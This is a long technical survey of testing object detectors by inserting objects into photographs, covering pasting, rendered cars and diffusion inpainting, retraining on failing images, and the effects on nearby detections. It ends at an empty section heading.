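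A calculation can show how much change the use of context could justify. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, so that 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. A tester adds a car to a street, and a distant cyclist's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. The odds that the cyclist is real have fallen from 1.04 (0.51/0.49) to 0.96 (0.49/0.51), a reduction of 8%. This would be rational if such cars were 8% less common in scenes with a cyclist than in similar scenes without one. That could easily be true, and even Tian and colleagues' relation requires only a similar result.

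Now suppose the same car makes the detector miss a clearly visible pedestrian it had scored at 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. To bring those odds below even, such a car would have to be more than 19 times less common in scenes with a pedestrian than in scenes without one. Cars and pedestrians often appear together on ordinary streets, so no sensible use of context could justify the miss, and both sides should call it a fault.

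The disagreement matters more between these two cases. If a score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.82. For that drop to be justified, the new object would have to be about a third as common in scenes that contain the old one as in scenes that don't. That may be true of only some pairs of objects, and a developer could check by counting how often they occur together in the training photographs. The calculation is only a guide, because many detectors' scores are not accurate probabilities.

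How problematic people find a decision is also a matter of degree. Tian and colleagues chose 100 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly but with a low score for relying on the object. They showed each photograph to five students, with a map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, and asked how problematic the decision was. Dropping uncertain answers left 80 results, 49 of which at least one student considered problematic. In the group that relied least on the object, 54% of the decisions drew objections from more than three students, compared with 6% in the group just below the cut-off. The students knew or could see that all the labels were correct, so they were judging the reasons for a decision and not its result.

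Whether a detector's output is wrong and whether the developer should change the detector are separate questions, and much of the dispute comes from mixing them. Using context can improve a detector's average accuracy and still make it miss a particular pedestrian. If the pedestrian is plainly visible in a conforming image, the output is wrong, whatever the reason for it. The value of context matters when deciding whether to change the detector, because a change that makes it detect this pedestrian could make it miss more objects elsewhere. For a self-driving car, unusual scenes deserve extra weight in that decision, because they can contain objects that the context makes less likely but the car most needs to detect, such as a pedestrian on a motorway.

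### Allowing small changes

A tester can avoid arguing about borderline cases by adding a margin to the relation in at least two ways. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, a tester using a starting-score rule counts a missed detection only if it scored at least 0.6 in the original image. Under a remaining-score rule, the tester reruns the detector on the edited image with a lower threshold and counts the detection as missed only if no matching box scores 0.4 or more.

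| Score before and after | No margin | Starting-score rule | Remaining-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, then 0.49 | violation | pass | pass |
| 0.58, then no box | violation | pass | violation |
| 0.62, then 0.48 | violation | violation | pass |
| 0.95, then no box | violation | violation | violation |

Under either rule, the borderline cyclist doesn't count as a fault and the pedestrian does. The rules differ on the other two. The starting-score rule misses an object that disappears completely if its first score was 0.58, the cyclist's score in the opening street example. The remaining-score rule catches that disappearance but needs scores below the normal threshold, which some commercial services don't provide.

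A margin can only reduce the number of violations, and it reduces them unevenly. Small and distant objects tend to have low scores, so the starting-score rule excludes many of them from the test, even though a car may soon reach a distant cyclist. The same margin also means different things for different detectors. Griffin and colleagues' results for Grounding DINO suggest that very few of its scores exceed 0.9, while another detector may score most clear objects above that. The margin could instead vary with the detector's uncertainty about each object. Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, combine tests of this general kind with Bayesian estimates of uncertainty, although their edits imitate realistic disturbances in a camera's working conditions.

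### Control images

A margin lets a tester ignore small changes but doesn't explain them. To find out why a detection disappeared, the tester can make extra versions of the same photograph that include some of the edits but not the new object.

The simplest control is the original image, re-saved, which shows the effects of compression and of an unstable detector. For a second control, the tester copies a car-shaped piece of empty road and pastes it where the car would go, so the image has a cut-out edge and altered pixels but no new object. If the detector finds the cyclist in both controls and misses the cyclist only when the car is there, the car itself is probably responsible.

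Suppose a tester does this for 1,000 insertions and finds that a detection disappears in 5 of the re-saved images, 30 of those with a patch of road, and 100 of those with a car. From these made-up numbers, the tester could estimate that re-saving explains about 5 of the 100 failures, the pasting another 25, and the cars about 70. The subtraction is rough and probably underestimates the effect of the edges, because a patch of road blends into the road around it better than a red car does. Patches from a brighter or darker road would give a stronger test.

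Woodlief and colleagues' recoloured cars are a partial control of this kind. Recolouring changes many pixels but adds no object, and it caused 53 inconsistencies, while adding cars caused 877. Changing many pixels is therefore not enough to produce most of the failures. But recolouring also creates no cut-out edge, wrong perspective or missing shadow, so the comparison doesn't show whether the additional failures come from these faults or from the added car itself.

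Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, used a better control for edges, though in training images. They trained detectors for five classes using only objects pasted into random scenes, and average AP fell from 48.7 to 33.9. Either the wrong surroundings or the pasted edges could have caused the drop. They then cut each object out of its own photograph, enlarged it by 20% to 50%, and pasted it back over the original. Every object now had artificial edges but the right surroundings, and AP rose to 51.6. Part of that gain probably came from the variety of sizes, but the edges clearly did little harm.

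A tester could use the same trick on a detector that is already trained. The tester cuts a parked car out of a photograph, enlarges it slightly and pastes it back in place, making sure it still covers nothing else. If the detector then stops detecting a cyclist across the street, the pasting caused the miss, since the car was there all along. If the detector loses the cyclist only when the tester adds a car to an empty space, the editing is a less likely explanation, and the argument about context becomes relevant.

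## 2020–2023: retraining detectors on the images that broke the relation

A developer who accepts that a violation is a fault can try to correct it by training the detector further on the edited images that caused the failure. If the detector stopped detecting a cyclist when a tester pasted a car nearby, the edited image becomes a training example with the cyclist labelled, and training adjusts the network to raise the cyclist's score.

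Unlike testing with the insertion relation, this kind of retraining needs labels. The developer can reuse the original image's labels for any number of edited images. For unlabelled photographs, the developer could use the detector's own output on the original image as labels, but that would also train the detector to repeat its mistakes.

After retraining a detector, researchers can measure its accuracy on ordinary photographs or count how often it still violates the relation. Either result can improve without the other, but most studies have measured only accuracy.

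### MetaOD's retraining experiment

Wang and Su trained an SSD detector built on MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, for 200,000 steps on 900 driving photographs from BDD. MetaOD found 18,707 edited images that caused failures. Wang and Su then trained the detector for 10,000 more steps in three ways and measured its accuracy as mean average precision (mAP). The mAP was 9.3 with no new images, 10.5 with 900 of the failing edited images, and 8.6 with 900 edited images that they had not selected for failure.

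The first version shows the effect of longer training alone, and the third shows the effect of adding pasted images without selecting them. Since the unselected images lowered mAP by 0.7, neither longer training nor more images explains the 1.2-point gain. Choosing images on which the detector failed seems to have helped.

The evidence for this is weak, because all three scores come from 100 evaluation images. BDD has ten classes, and if Wang and Su used all of them, a rise of 12 points in one class's AP would raise mAP by 1.2. For a rare class, reordering a few boxes can cause such a rise. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

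The detector was also very inaccurate throughout. It was trained for 200,000 steps on 900 photographs, so even at one photograph per step it would have seen each one about 222 times, and it had probably memorised many of them. A detector in that state may benefit from new images in ways that a well-trained one would not, and the result is weak evidence about the commercial services that MetaOD tested.

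Another problem is that Wang and Su reused the original labels without adding one for the inserted object. When the detector found a pasted car, training treated this as a false detection and lowered the car's score. This could teach the detector that some things that look like cars are not cars, making it less accurate on real ones. The missing labels may be why the unselected images did harm, although the failing images had the same flaw.

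The detector could also learn to ignore anything with a cut-out edge. It might then violate the insertion relation less often on pasted images without being any more stable when a real car drives into view. Because the program placed the objects, it could add the missing labels automatically.

Wang and Su left a second round of testing on the retrained detector to future work, so they showed that retraining improved accuracy but not whether it reduced violations. They had 17,807 failing images that they had not used for training, but retesting on those alone would have exaggerated any improvement.

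Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 1,000 images with inserted objects, and in half of these failures the score is so close to the threshold that any further training could change the result. The retrained detector might pass 50 of the 100 images it failed before and fail 50 of the 900 it passed. Its failure rate is still 10%, but a tester who reruns only the 100 old failures would see the rate fall from 100% to 50%. A fair retest therefore has to include images that the detector originally passed.

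### The Kyushu University test

In 2023, Wang and colleagues at Kyushu University (not the group that developed MetaOD) retrained a detector, retested it, and counted both the failures that had disappeared and the new ones that had appeared.

The researchers used a version of YOLO, which they call Bayesian YOLO, that estimates its own uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The detector processes the same image several times while randomly switching off parts of its network. If the box and class stay nearly the same each time, the uncertainty is low. In this study, most of the uncertainty was about the position of the box, so they added the box and class uncertainties together.

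The test follows one object at a time. The researchers began with 183,361 objects in COCO photographs that the detector found reliably, with a score above 0.7. Unlike the usual confidence score, this score is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer, multiplied by the IoU between its box and the human-drawn one. For example, a probability of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.90 give a score of 0.86.

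For each of these objects, the program chooses cut-outs of a suitable size that resemble the background. It positions them using Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The program draws a contour around the most influential region and places the new object at a distance from it, then at 50%, 25% and 12.5% of that distance, and finally at the contour. It makes 100 edited images at each of these five distances, or 500 per object. The failure rate is the share of these images in which the detector no longer detects the original object, changes its class, or gives it a clearly different box.

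MetaOD measures closeness from bounding boxes, which can be misleading for a triangular object because the corners of its box are empty. Using the Grad-CAM contour avoids this problem. It also fits the idea of feature interference, since the region that influences a detection can extend beyond the object. The test runs the same number of trials at every distance, which avoids the inflated counts of MetaOD's search.

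This test is narrower than the insertion relation, however, because it checks only the chosen object and ignores errors such as a spurious detection elsewhere in the photograph. The researchers kept the objects from covering each other "as much as possible", but the influential region can be smaller than the object, so some insertions at the contour may still have hidden part of it. They report only combined failure rates, although rates for each distance would have helped to show how much this mattered.

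### Detections with low uncertainty failed more often

Wang and colleagues divided the objects into five levels of uncertainty and five levels of score, and compared the failure rates of the combinations. Objects with high scores failed less often, but among objects with similar scores, those with *low* uncertainty failed more often. The failure rate was close to zero for objects with high scores, especially if their uncertainty was not low.

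This is surprising, because a detection the model is sure about should be the hardest to disturb. The researchers observe that the most uncertain objects mostly came from complicated scenes with many objects. One more object may make less difference in a crowded scene than in an empty one.

Another possible reason is that dropout changes the network but not the photograph. Low uncertainty shows that a detection is stable under small changes to the network. A detector that consistently relies on an object's surroundings can therefore have low uncertainty and still fail when another object is inserted nearby.

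The groups were uneven, with 66,872 objects at the lowest level of uncertainty and only 4,687 at the highest, and no objects had both high uncertainty and high scores. Still, if the pattern holds for other detectors, a tester should not use this kind of uncertainty to dismiss violations, because excluding uncertain objects would remove the ones that fail least.

The researchers treat a fall in uncertainty after retraining as a sign of a more robust detector, but their first result is that detections with low uncertainty are more fragile. The failure rate is therefore the better measure of whether retraining worked.

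### Retraining on failure locations

To retrain the detector, Wang and colleagues made new training images from the photographs with failures. In five of the training sets, they inserted between one and five objects at places where an insertion had caused a failure. In five others, they inserted the same numbers of objects at random places. The failure rate before retraining was 14.2%.

| Objects inserted per image | Failure rate, random locations | Failure rate, failure locations | Share of objects that got worse, random locations | Share of objects that got worse, failure locations |
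|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.3% | 39.3% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 12.5% | 40.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 10.3% | 38.3% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 10.5% | 33.3% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 11.4% | 36.4% | 32.4% |

All five sets built from failure locations lowered the failure rate. The best, with three objects per image, lowered it by a little over a quarter, to 10.3%. Of the five sets built from random locations, three lowered the rate slightly and two raised it. The choice of location made a difference of 0.3 percentage points with one inserted object per image and 3.8 with three. Inserting more than three did not help further. The researchers found that many insertions in one image are likely to overlap, which may explain this.

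The random sets are a useful control because they contain just as many pasted objects. They suggest that the detector did not improve merely by getting used to cut-out edges. However, the researchers built the training images from photographs in the first test, then compared results for the same objects before and after retraining. Training on failure locations therefore showed the detector the same photographs and positions that had caused failures, while training on random locations showed it those photographs but mostly other positions. Some of the advantage of training on failure locations could come from memorising these cases. The retest does not show whether the failure rate would also fall on new photographs.

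Wang and colleagues also don't report the retrained detector's mAP. The failure rate alone can't show whether retraining made the detector miss more objects in ordinary photographs, which would outweigh the benefit of fewer failures near pasted objects.

### Repaired failures and new ones

Even in the best case, 26.2% of the objects failed more often after retraining. Another 40.5% failed less often, and 33.1% had almost no failures, though some of those may have had almost none before retraining.

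Some of the objects that got worse probably did so by chance. If an object's true failure rate stays at 14%, its measured rate over 500 images will typically vary by about 1.6 points, so two rounds of testing with different insertions will rarely give the same number. If retraining did nothing, about as many objects should get better as get worse. This happened with three random insertions per image, where 37.8% improved and 38.3% got worse. With three failure locations, clearly more objects improved than got worse.

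The new failures are probably not all due to chance, because retraining changes weights that the detector uses for every object. An adjustment that raises the score of a cyclist beside a car also changes the scores of dogs and chairs, and some of these fall below the threshold. The researchers call the new failures overfitting and consider them hard to avoid.

The researchers tried to reduce the failures by looking at where they occurred. In a preliminary experiment, the failure locations were clustered for 36.4% of the data and scattered for the rest. The researchers then retrained the detector on animal photographs. When they inserted the new objects into the clusters, retraining repaired 3.31 failures per 100 edited images and introduced 1.84. When they used random failure locations in the same kind of photograph, it repaired 2.57 and introduced 2.66.

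A cluster of failures probably indicates a real weakness, such as the detector relying on a strip of background to recognise the animal. An isolated failure is more likely to come from a borderline score, so the detector can learn less from it.

However, the study's counts do not add up. The number of failures after retraining should equal the number before, minus those repaired, plus any new ones. The reported average before retraining was 12.39 failures per 100 edited images.

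| Photographs and places for the inserted objects | Repaired | New | Total expected from these counts | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered failures, inserted into the cluster | 3.31 | 1.84 | 10.92 | 7.52 |
| Clustered failures, random failure locations | 2.57 | 2.66 | 12.48 | 11.41 |
| Scattered failures, near the contour | 1.46 | 1.62 | 12.55 | 8.15 |
| Scattered failures, far from the contour | 1.29 | 1.37 | 12.47 | 7.43 |

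The reported totals indicate that retraining removed more than a third of the failures even where they were scattered, but the counts of repaired and new failures indicate very slightly worse results on those photographs. Insertions into clusters are the only case where both sets of figures show fewer failures after retraining, by either 1.47 or 4.87 per 100 images depending on the set.

Using a different starting failure rate for each group does not resolve this. In the preliminary experiment, the failure rate was 11.4% for the clustered data and 18.9% for the scattered data. Starting from 18.9% would widen the gap for scattered failures, since the expected totals would be about 19. The weighted average of these rates is 16.2%, which matches neither 14.2% nor 12.39%, though the preliminary experiment may have used different photographs.

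The uncertainty values contain a smaller discrepancy. The five levels and their sizes imply an average of 1.93 over all objects, but the study's figure is 2.21. These discrepancies don't prove that the main comparison of failure locations with random ones is wrong, but the detailed figures need checking against the raw data before anyone relies on them.

The researchers also compared how well retraining repaired failures on different kinds of object. For objects with low uncertainty, retraining with inserted objects that also had low uncertainty repaired 3.451 failures per 100 images and introduced only 0.036. For objects with high uncertainty, retraining introduced more failures than it repaired with every kind of inserted object they tried. In one case, it introduced 1.825 failures and repaired 0.875. The objects with low uncertainty had failed more often before retraining, so they had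 more failures to repair. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate retraining on objects with low uncertainty.

### Large gains on rendered cars

*MultiTest* reports much larger improvements, but these are in accuracy on edited images. MultiTest's developers generated 1,000 edited scenes for each of five systems, added 20% of them to the ordinary training data, and tested the retrained system on the other 80%. The system most relevant to the insertion relation is the camera-only detector, Cascade R-CNN, whose AP on the edited scenes rose from 60.21 to 94.86.

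The test scenes were not in the training data, but the same program made both sets, using 3D car models from the same collection. Because the detector must find the inserted cars as well as the original ones, AP rises even if it learns only what rendered cars look like. For example, if a scene contains three real cars and two rendered ones, a detector that finds only the three real cars has a recall of 60%. Retraining could raise this to 100% without changing how the detector handles real cars.

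The developers did not recount the errors after retraining, so their results do not show how many of the cars already in the images the detector stopped missing. The developers also did not report the retrained detector's score on unedited photographs.

Searching for difficult scenes added little. When the developers retrained Cascade R-CNN on scenes with randomly chosen positions, it reached 93.20, so 95% of the gain did not depend on finding failures first. In contrast, Wang and Su and Wang and colleagues found that retraining on images chosen for their failures worked better than retraining on unselected or random ones. Random scenes probably worked nearly as well here because any rendered car helps a detector learn to recognise rendered cars, whether or not it caused an error.

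The developers also retrained the systems on images made with MetaOD's method. Cascade R-CNN scored 60.03 afterwards, almost the same as before. Among the systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, FConv's score on the camera part of the task fell from 70.56 to 62.46, while CLOCs' rose from 71.10 to 80.36. The developers suggest that such images help little because the pasted car does not match the laser data. This may be true of the combined systems, but it cannot explain the result for Cascade R-CNN, which uses no laser data.

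A simpler reason may be the choice of test images. The developers give one starting score per system for all the retraining methods, so they probably tested every version on the scenes with rendered cars. A detector retrained on flat cut-outs had no chance to learn what those cars look like, so the comparison does not show how well retraining on MetaOD's images would prevent the failures MetaOD finds.

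### Added traffic lights

A later tool, *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested traffic light detectors with twelve kinds of edit, including rain, fog, motion blur and changed colours. One of the twelve copies existing traffic lights and pastes them beside the originals. Unlike MetaOD's retraining images, the resulting images have labels for the new lights.

The researchers trained YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD on two collections of traffic light photographs. They then retrained each detector with a fifth of the edited training images and measured mAP on separate test images, both edited and unedited. Retraining raised mAP on the edited images by 67.5% on average and hardly changed it on the unedited ones.

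That average covers all twelve edits, and the largest gains came from rotated lights and fog. Lu and colleagues show the result for added lights only in charts, without exact figures. They measured accuracy rather than violations, so a higher score could mean the detectors found more of the pasted lights, more of the original ones, or both.

Training on all the edits together nearly closed the gap between edited and unedited images. A retrained YOLOv5 detector scored 60.8 on the edited images from one collection, up from about 41.6. The original detector had scored 61.5 on the unedited images. The test images may not be fully independent of the training images. The collection consists of video sequences, so if the researchers divided the frames at random, some test images were almost identical to training images.

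Their experiment also examined whether unrealistic images could damage a detector. People judged 27.9% of the edited images unnatural. YOLOv5 and YOLOX models retrained without these images did about as well on natural images as models retrained with them. Unnatural images can therefore be harmless among thousands of training examples, even if they make poor tests.

### Accuracy without failing images

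Training on images with inserted objects can improve a detector's accuracy on real photographs even if nobody selects the images that cause failures. Petersen, Abati and colleagues (2025), in *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN on 67,279 real driving photographs and the same number of edited ones. A generative model painted about six new objects into each edited photograph. The researchers compared random positions for these objects with positions that suited the road and the distance from the camera.

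On 16,445 real validation photographs, the detector's mAP was 37.8 when trained without edited images, 38.2 when trained with objects inserted at random positions, and 39.2 with plausible positions. At a higher image resolution, the three scores were 50.4, 51.3 and 52.0. The gain from plausible positions is about as large as the one in MetaOD's experiment, but it was measured on over 160 times as many images, and the detector was much more accurate to begin with.

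Most of the benefit went to rare classes. In the lower-resolution experiment, AP rose by 2.5 points for motorcycles, by 0.3 for cars and not at all for pedestrians. This suggests that the new objects helped mainly by adding examples of classes that were rare in the training data. These gains don't show whether an inserted motorcycle still makes the detector miss a nearby pedestrian, which Petersen and colleagues did not test.

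None of these experiments counted violations of the full insertion relation on photographs kept out of the retraining. A developer could divide labelled photographs into two groups, retrain on failures from the first, and test the old and new detectors on the second, inserting the same objects at the same positions. If the true failure rate fell from 14% to 10%, a test on about 1,000 new photographs with one insertion each would have roughly an 80% chance of revealing the drop. The developer could also use the labels to check whether the retrained detector had become more stable or had merely stopped detecting the objects it used to lose.

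## 2023–2026: objects painted in by generative models

A tester can also have a generative model paint a new object into the photograph. Wang and Su considered this for MetaOD in 2019 but decided against it. The usual image generators at the time were GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Wang and Su thought GANs blended objects blurrily, were hard to train for arbitrary scenes, and gave no "principled guarantee" about the images they produced.

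Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs. They produce sharp images of almost anything, and testers can use ready-made ones instead of training their own, but there is still no guarantee of what the images will contain. The insertion relation assumes that the other objects in the image are unchanged. Pasting satisfies this assumption because it leaves every other pixel alone, but a generative model may also change pixels outside the inserted object.

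### How diffusion inpainting works

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images. During training, a program mixes each image with random noise, and the network learns to undo the mixing. The program usually works on a compressed version of the image, which is a grid of numbers. In the version used by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation*, each number z in the grid becomes

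z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

where ε is random noise and t sets the amount of noise, from 0 for none to 1 for pure noise. The network receives the noisy grid and t, and has to predict ε − z. Suppose z is 0.8, ε is −0.4 and t is 0.5. Then z_t is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting t times the prediction from z_t gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original value. When there is a lot of noise, the network can only make a rough guess, so the program generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

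Inpainting applies this process to part of a photograph. The tester supplies the photograph, a mask that marks the area to fill, and a text prompt such as "a red car". At every step, the network also receives the photograph with the masked area blanked out, so it can paint a car that matches the road and the lighting, without a cut-out edge.

In *MObI*, Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared the realism of inpainted and pasted objects. Their model takes a picture of the desired object instead of a text prompt. They replaced 200 cars and pedestrians in driving scenes with others of the same class and measured the distance between the results and real image patches. The distance, which is lower for more realistic images, was 15.29 for copying and pasting and 9.00 for their model. The sample is small for this measure, and the result doesn't show whether a detector would make fewer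 errors on the inpainted images.

Shadows are harder because an object's shadow usually falls outside its outline, so a mask that fits a car tightly leaves the model no room to paint one. *PhysInsert* (2026) describes a model trained on 12,951 pairs of images showing a scene with and without an object, so that it also learns to add the object's effects on its surroundings. An image that satisfies the insertion relation may therefore need changes well beyond the new object, such as a shadow on empty road, but those changes can't include repainting a cyclist who was already there.

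In *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (2023), Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas were among the first to use inpainting for software tests. They tested image classifiers, not detectors, and replaced the main object in a photograph, for example putting a panda in place of a dog in the back seat of a car. They tried three automatic measures to filter out bad images. On their COCO photographs, 58% of the edited images passed a comparison with the prompt, while 49% and 92% passed two comparisons with original images. These pass rates differ so much that the choice of filter largely determines which images end up in the test.

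### What can go wrong in the image

Sometimes the model doesn't add the requested object. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to replace seals with boats in 44 drone photographs using the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. In 24 of them, the model removed the seal but didn't add a boat. In a survey in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026), most raters could see the requested object in only 72% to 82% of inpainted news photographs, depending on the model.

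Edited images that contain no new object make a detector look more stable than it is. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edited images, 250 of which contain no new object, and finds 75 violations, all in the other 750. The violation rate is 7.5% for the whole set but 10% for the images that test the relation.

Other failures make a detector look worse than it is. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) discusses models that add objects nobody requested. If a model is asked for a car and paints a car and a pedestrian, a detector that correctly reports both appears to have made a false detection. If the model paints over a distant cyclist, a detector that correctly stops reporting the cyclist appears to have missed one. *SparseWAM* (2026), a paper on self-driving models, warns that generative editing "can fail silently", for instance by altering unrelated road users.

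The risk is greatest with general-purpose editors that take a written instruction and no mask, because they can repaint the whole photograph. Huang and colleagues asked several models to add one to five objects to driving photographs from BDD and preserve everything else. They then measured the difference outside the edited areas with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike. The editors FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 27.8 and 24.1 decibels, and their own system, which fills planned boxes, scored 31.1. These scores correspond to typical differences of about 10, 16 and 7 levels per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They write that a newer commercial editor, GPT-Image-2.5-Pro, seemed better at several aspects of the task, but they didn't measure it in the same way.

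### Checking that the other objects are unchanged

Averaging pixel differences over a whole image can hide a small but important change. Suppose an editor deletes a distant cyclist of 20 by 40 pixels from a photograph of 1,280 by 720 pixels, changing each of those pixels by 60 levels and leaving the rest of the photograph untouched. The mean squared difference is 800 × 60² / 921,600 = 3.1, which gives a PSNR of 43 decibels. If the editor instead brightens the whole photograph by 5 levels, the mean squared difference is 25 and the PSNR is 34 decibels, a worse score for a harmless change. A tester should therefore compare the pixels inside each existing object's box separately.

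Some editors also shift the picture slightly, which changes many pixels without changing the scene. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that aligns the edited image with the original before counting the changed pixels inside and outside the mask. A good edit changes many pixels inside the mask and few outside it. Because the alignment can bend the image locally, it might also hide a real change, such as a cyclist the editor has moved by a few pixels.

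It is safer to copy only the edited region back into the original photograph, which leaves every other pixel unchanged. Buburuzan and colleagues copy back the new object's box and blur the transition. But the box also contains some background, and they found that their model sometimes altered background objects that overlapped the box substantially. Copying back can also cut off the new object's shadow. If the model has changed the colours slightly, copying back leaves a visible seam, as *Aligned Stable Inpainting* points out, so the test image again contains an artificial edge.

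People can judge whether a change matters, but they need broad instructions. For *SparseWAM*, two annotators checked that in every edited photograph the edit was complete, the road, camera position and other road users were unchanged, and the picture looked real. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) also had two people check each edited image, but asked them only whether the target object was gone. Someone answering that question could overlook a cup that had vanished from the other side of the room, so the researchers also compared the pixels outside the mask. In one of their photographs, removing a television with a pink backlight also removed the pink glow from the wall. A strict pixel check might reject this edit, even though the glow would also have disappeared if someone had removed the real television.

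A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can do some of this review. *VibeEdit* (2026) lists yes-or-no questions for the model to answer, such as whether everything outside the target box stayed the same and whether a second copy of the new object appeared elsewhere. This is cheaper than human review, but the model may miss small objects, which are also the ones detectors miss most easily.

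A detector is a poor choice for checking whether the generator preserved the original objects. Huang and colleagues match a detector's boxes in the original and edited images at an IoU of 0.5, and treat an original object without a match as one that the generator failed to preserve. MetaOD makes almost the same comparison but counts a missing match as a detector error. The comparison alone can't show which explanation is right, so a tester who discarded every image that failed it would also discard the images that reveal detector errors.

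### Unusual objects in street scenes

The largest of these experiments on detectors tested whether the detectors could find the new object. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) studied open-vocabulary detectors, which detect whatever a text prompt names instead of a fixed list of classes. The study began with 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with small hazards such as toys on the road. Each photograph had one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels.

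They painted a new object over the real one, prompting the model with up to four random dictionary words to get strange results. Twenty attempts per photograph gave 3,580 images. They checked these by hand and discarded those in which the model had painted no object or had only changed the background, which left 3,539. They counted an object as missed if the detector produced no box with a score of at least 0.1 and an IoU above 0.5 with the labelled box.

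| Detector | Prompt | Real objects missed (of 179) | Generated objects missed (of 3,539) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 25 (14%) | 582 (16%) |
| Grounding DINO | "something on the street" | 79 (44%) | 1,921 (54%) |
| OmDet | "object" | 27 (15%) | 879 (25%) |
| MDETR | "object" | 38 (21%) | 1,334 (38%) |
| YOLO-World | "object" | 157 (88%) | 3,158 (89%) |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 46 (26%) | 1,747 (49%) |
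| Faster R-CNN | none | 142 (79%) | 1,356 (38%) |

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed generated objects about as often as real ones. The gap of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since there were only 179 real objects. Changing the prompt to "something on the street" made a much larger difference, roughly tripling the misses.

The detector may have found some of the generated objects that were counted as missed. The labelled box was drawn around the real object, and a generated object could be smaller or sit to one side. If it filled only the left 40% of the box, a perfect detection would have an IoU of 0.4 and count as a miss. For this reason, Mütze and colleagues lowered the IoU cut-off to 0.1 in a related experiment where the generated objects were often smaller.

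Mütze and colleagues made four sets of generated images with slightly different settings and ranked the scenes in each set by the number of missed objects. The rankings were similar across the generated sets, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, and correlated at 0.44 to 0.61 with the ranking from the real photographs. Each scene had its objects in one fixed place, so the researchers also painted 2,000 random objects at random places on the road in each of several scenes. Grounding DINO's misses formed clusters, even in scenes where it had found most objects at the original place. The misses still formed clusters when the researchers painted only robots into a scene from another collection. Mütze and colleagues concluded that an object's location affects detection more than its type does.

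The clusters were in different places for different detectors and prompts, which suggests that they are not simply places where the generator paints badly. But the evidence for them comes mainly from maps of selected scenes, so it is unclear how much of the variation is explained by location.

Mütze and colleagues also tested edits without a generated object, like the control images described earlier. Grounding DINO detected 175 of 179 plain white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, so a sharp outline can be enough to trigger a detection. It detected only 1 of 16 copied patches of road. It detected none of 21 areas where the generative model had removed the object and painted background, so inpainting alone didn't usually produce a detection.

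These results don't test the insertion relation, because Mütze and colleagues didn't check whether the detectors still found the cars and pedestrians elsewhere in the scene. A tester could check this by running a detector on the images with objects at random places, leaving out any in which the new object covers an old one, and comparing the remaining detections with those in the original photograph.

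### Effects on neighbouring objects

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues' seal study offers a little evidence about how inserting one object affects the detection of others. They trained a YOLOv9 detector on drone photographs from Glacier Bay in Alaska, then used Stable Diffusion to replace detected seals with ice or water. In some photographs, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another, so adding the first seal back would lower it. This would violate the insertion relation only if the second seal's score fell below the confidence threshold.

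The researchers show one example and don't report how often this happened or how large the changes were. The second seal's score could have risen because the first seal no longer affected its features, as in the elephant experiment, or because the generative model slightly repainted the second seal. Comparing the second seal's pixels in the two images would help tell which explanation is right.

The same detector hardly depended on the background. When the researchers placed the original seals in 15 new settings, including deserts and offices, the detections disappeared in only 42 of 660 images. Apparently, a nearby object of the same class can affect a detector's output even when a completely new background rarely does.

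Inpainting is slow, which limits larger tests. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days for 50,000 images on one high-end graphics card, though they expect faster models to cut the time greatly. At the cited rate of 8.6 seconds per image, making MetaOD's 292,206 edited images would take 29 days.

Buburuzan and colleagues replaced 372 cars and pedestrians with generated versions of the same objects and ran a detector on the edited scenes. In the examples they show, the boxes of the untouched objects stayed "almost identical". Across all the edited scenes, AP fell only from 88.5 to 87.8 for cars and from 87.3 to 86.3 for pedestrians.

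This is weak evidence that camera-based detectors satisfy the insertion relation. The detector also used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, so it had a second source of information about every untouched object. The edit was also mild, more like a control image than an insertion, because each scene had the same objects in the same places before and after. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a longer account of the work, gives a score threshold of 0.08, so a detection could lose most of its confidence and still appear in the output.

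### Related tests in 2026

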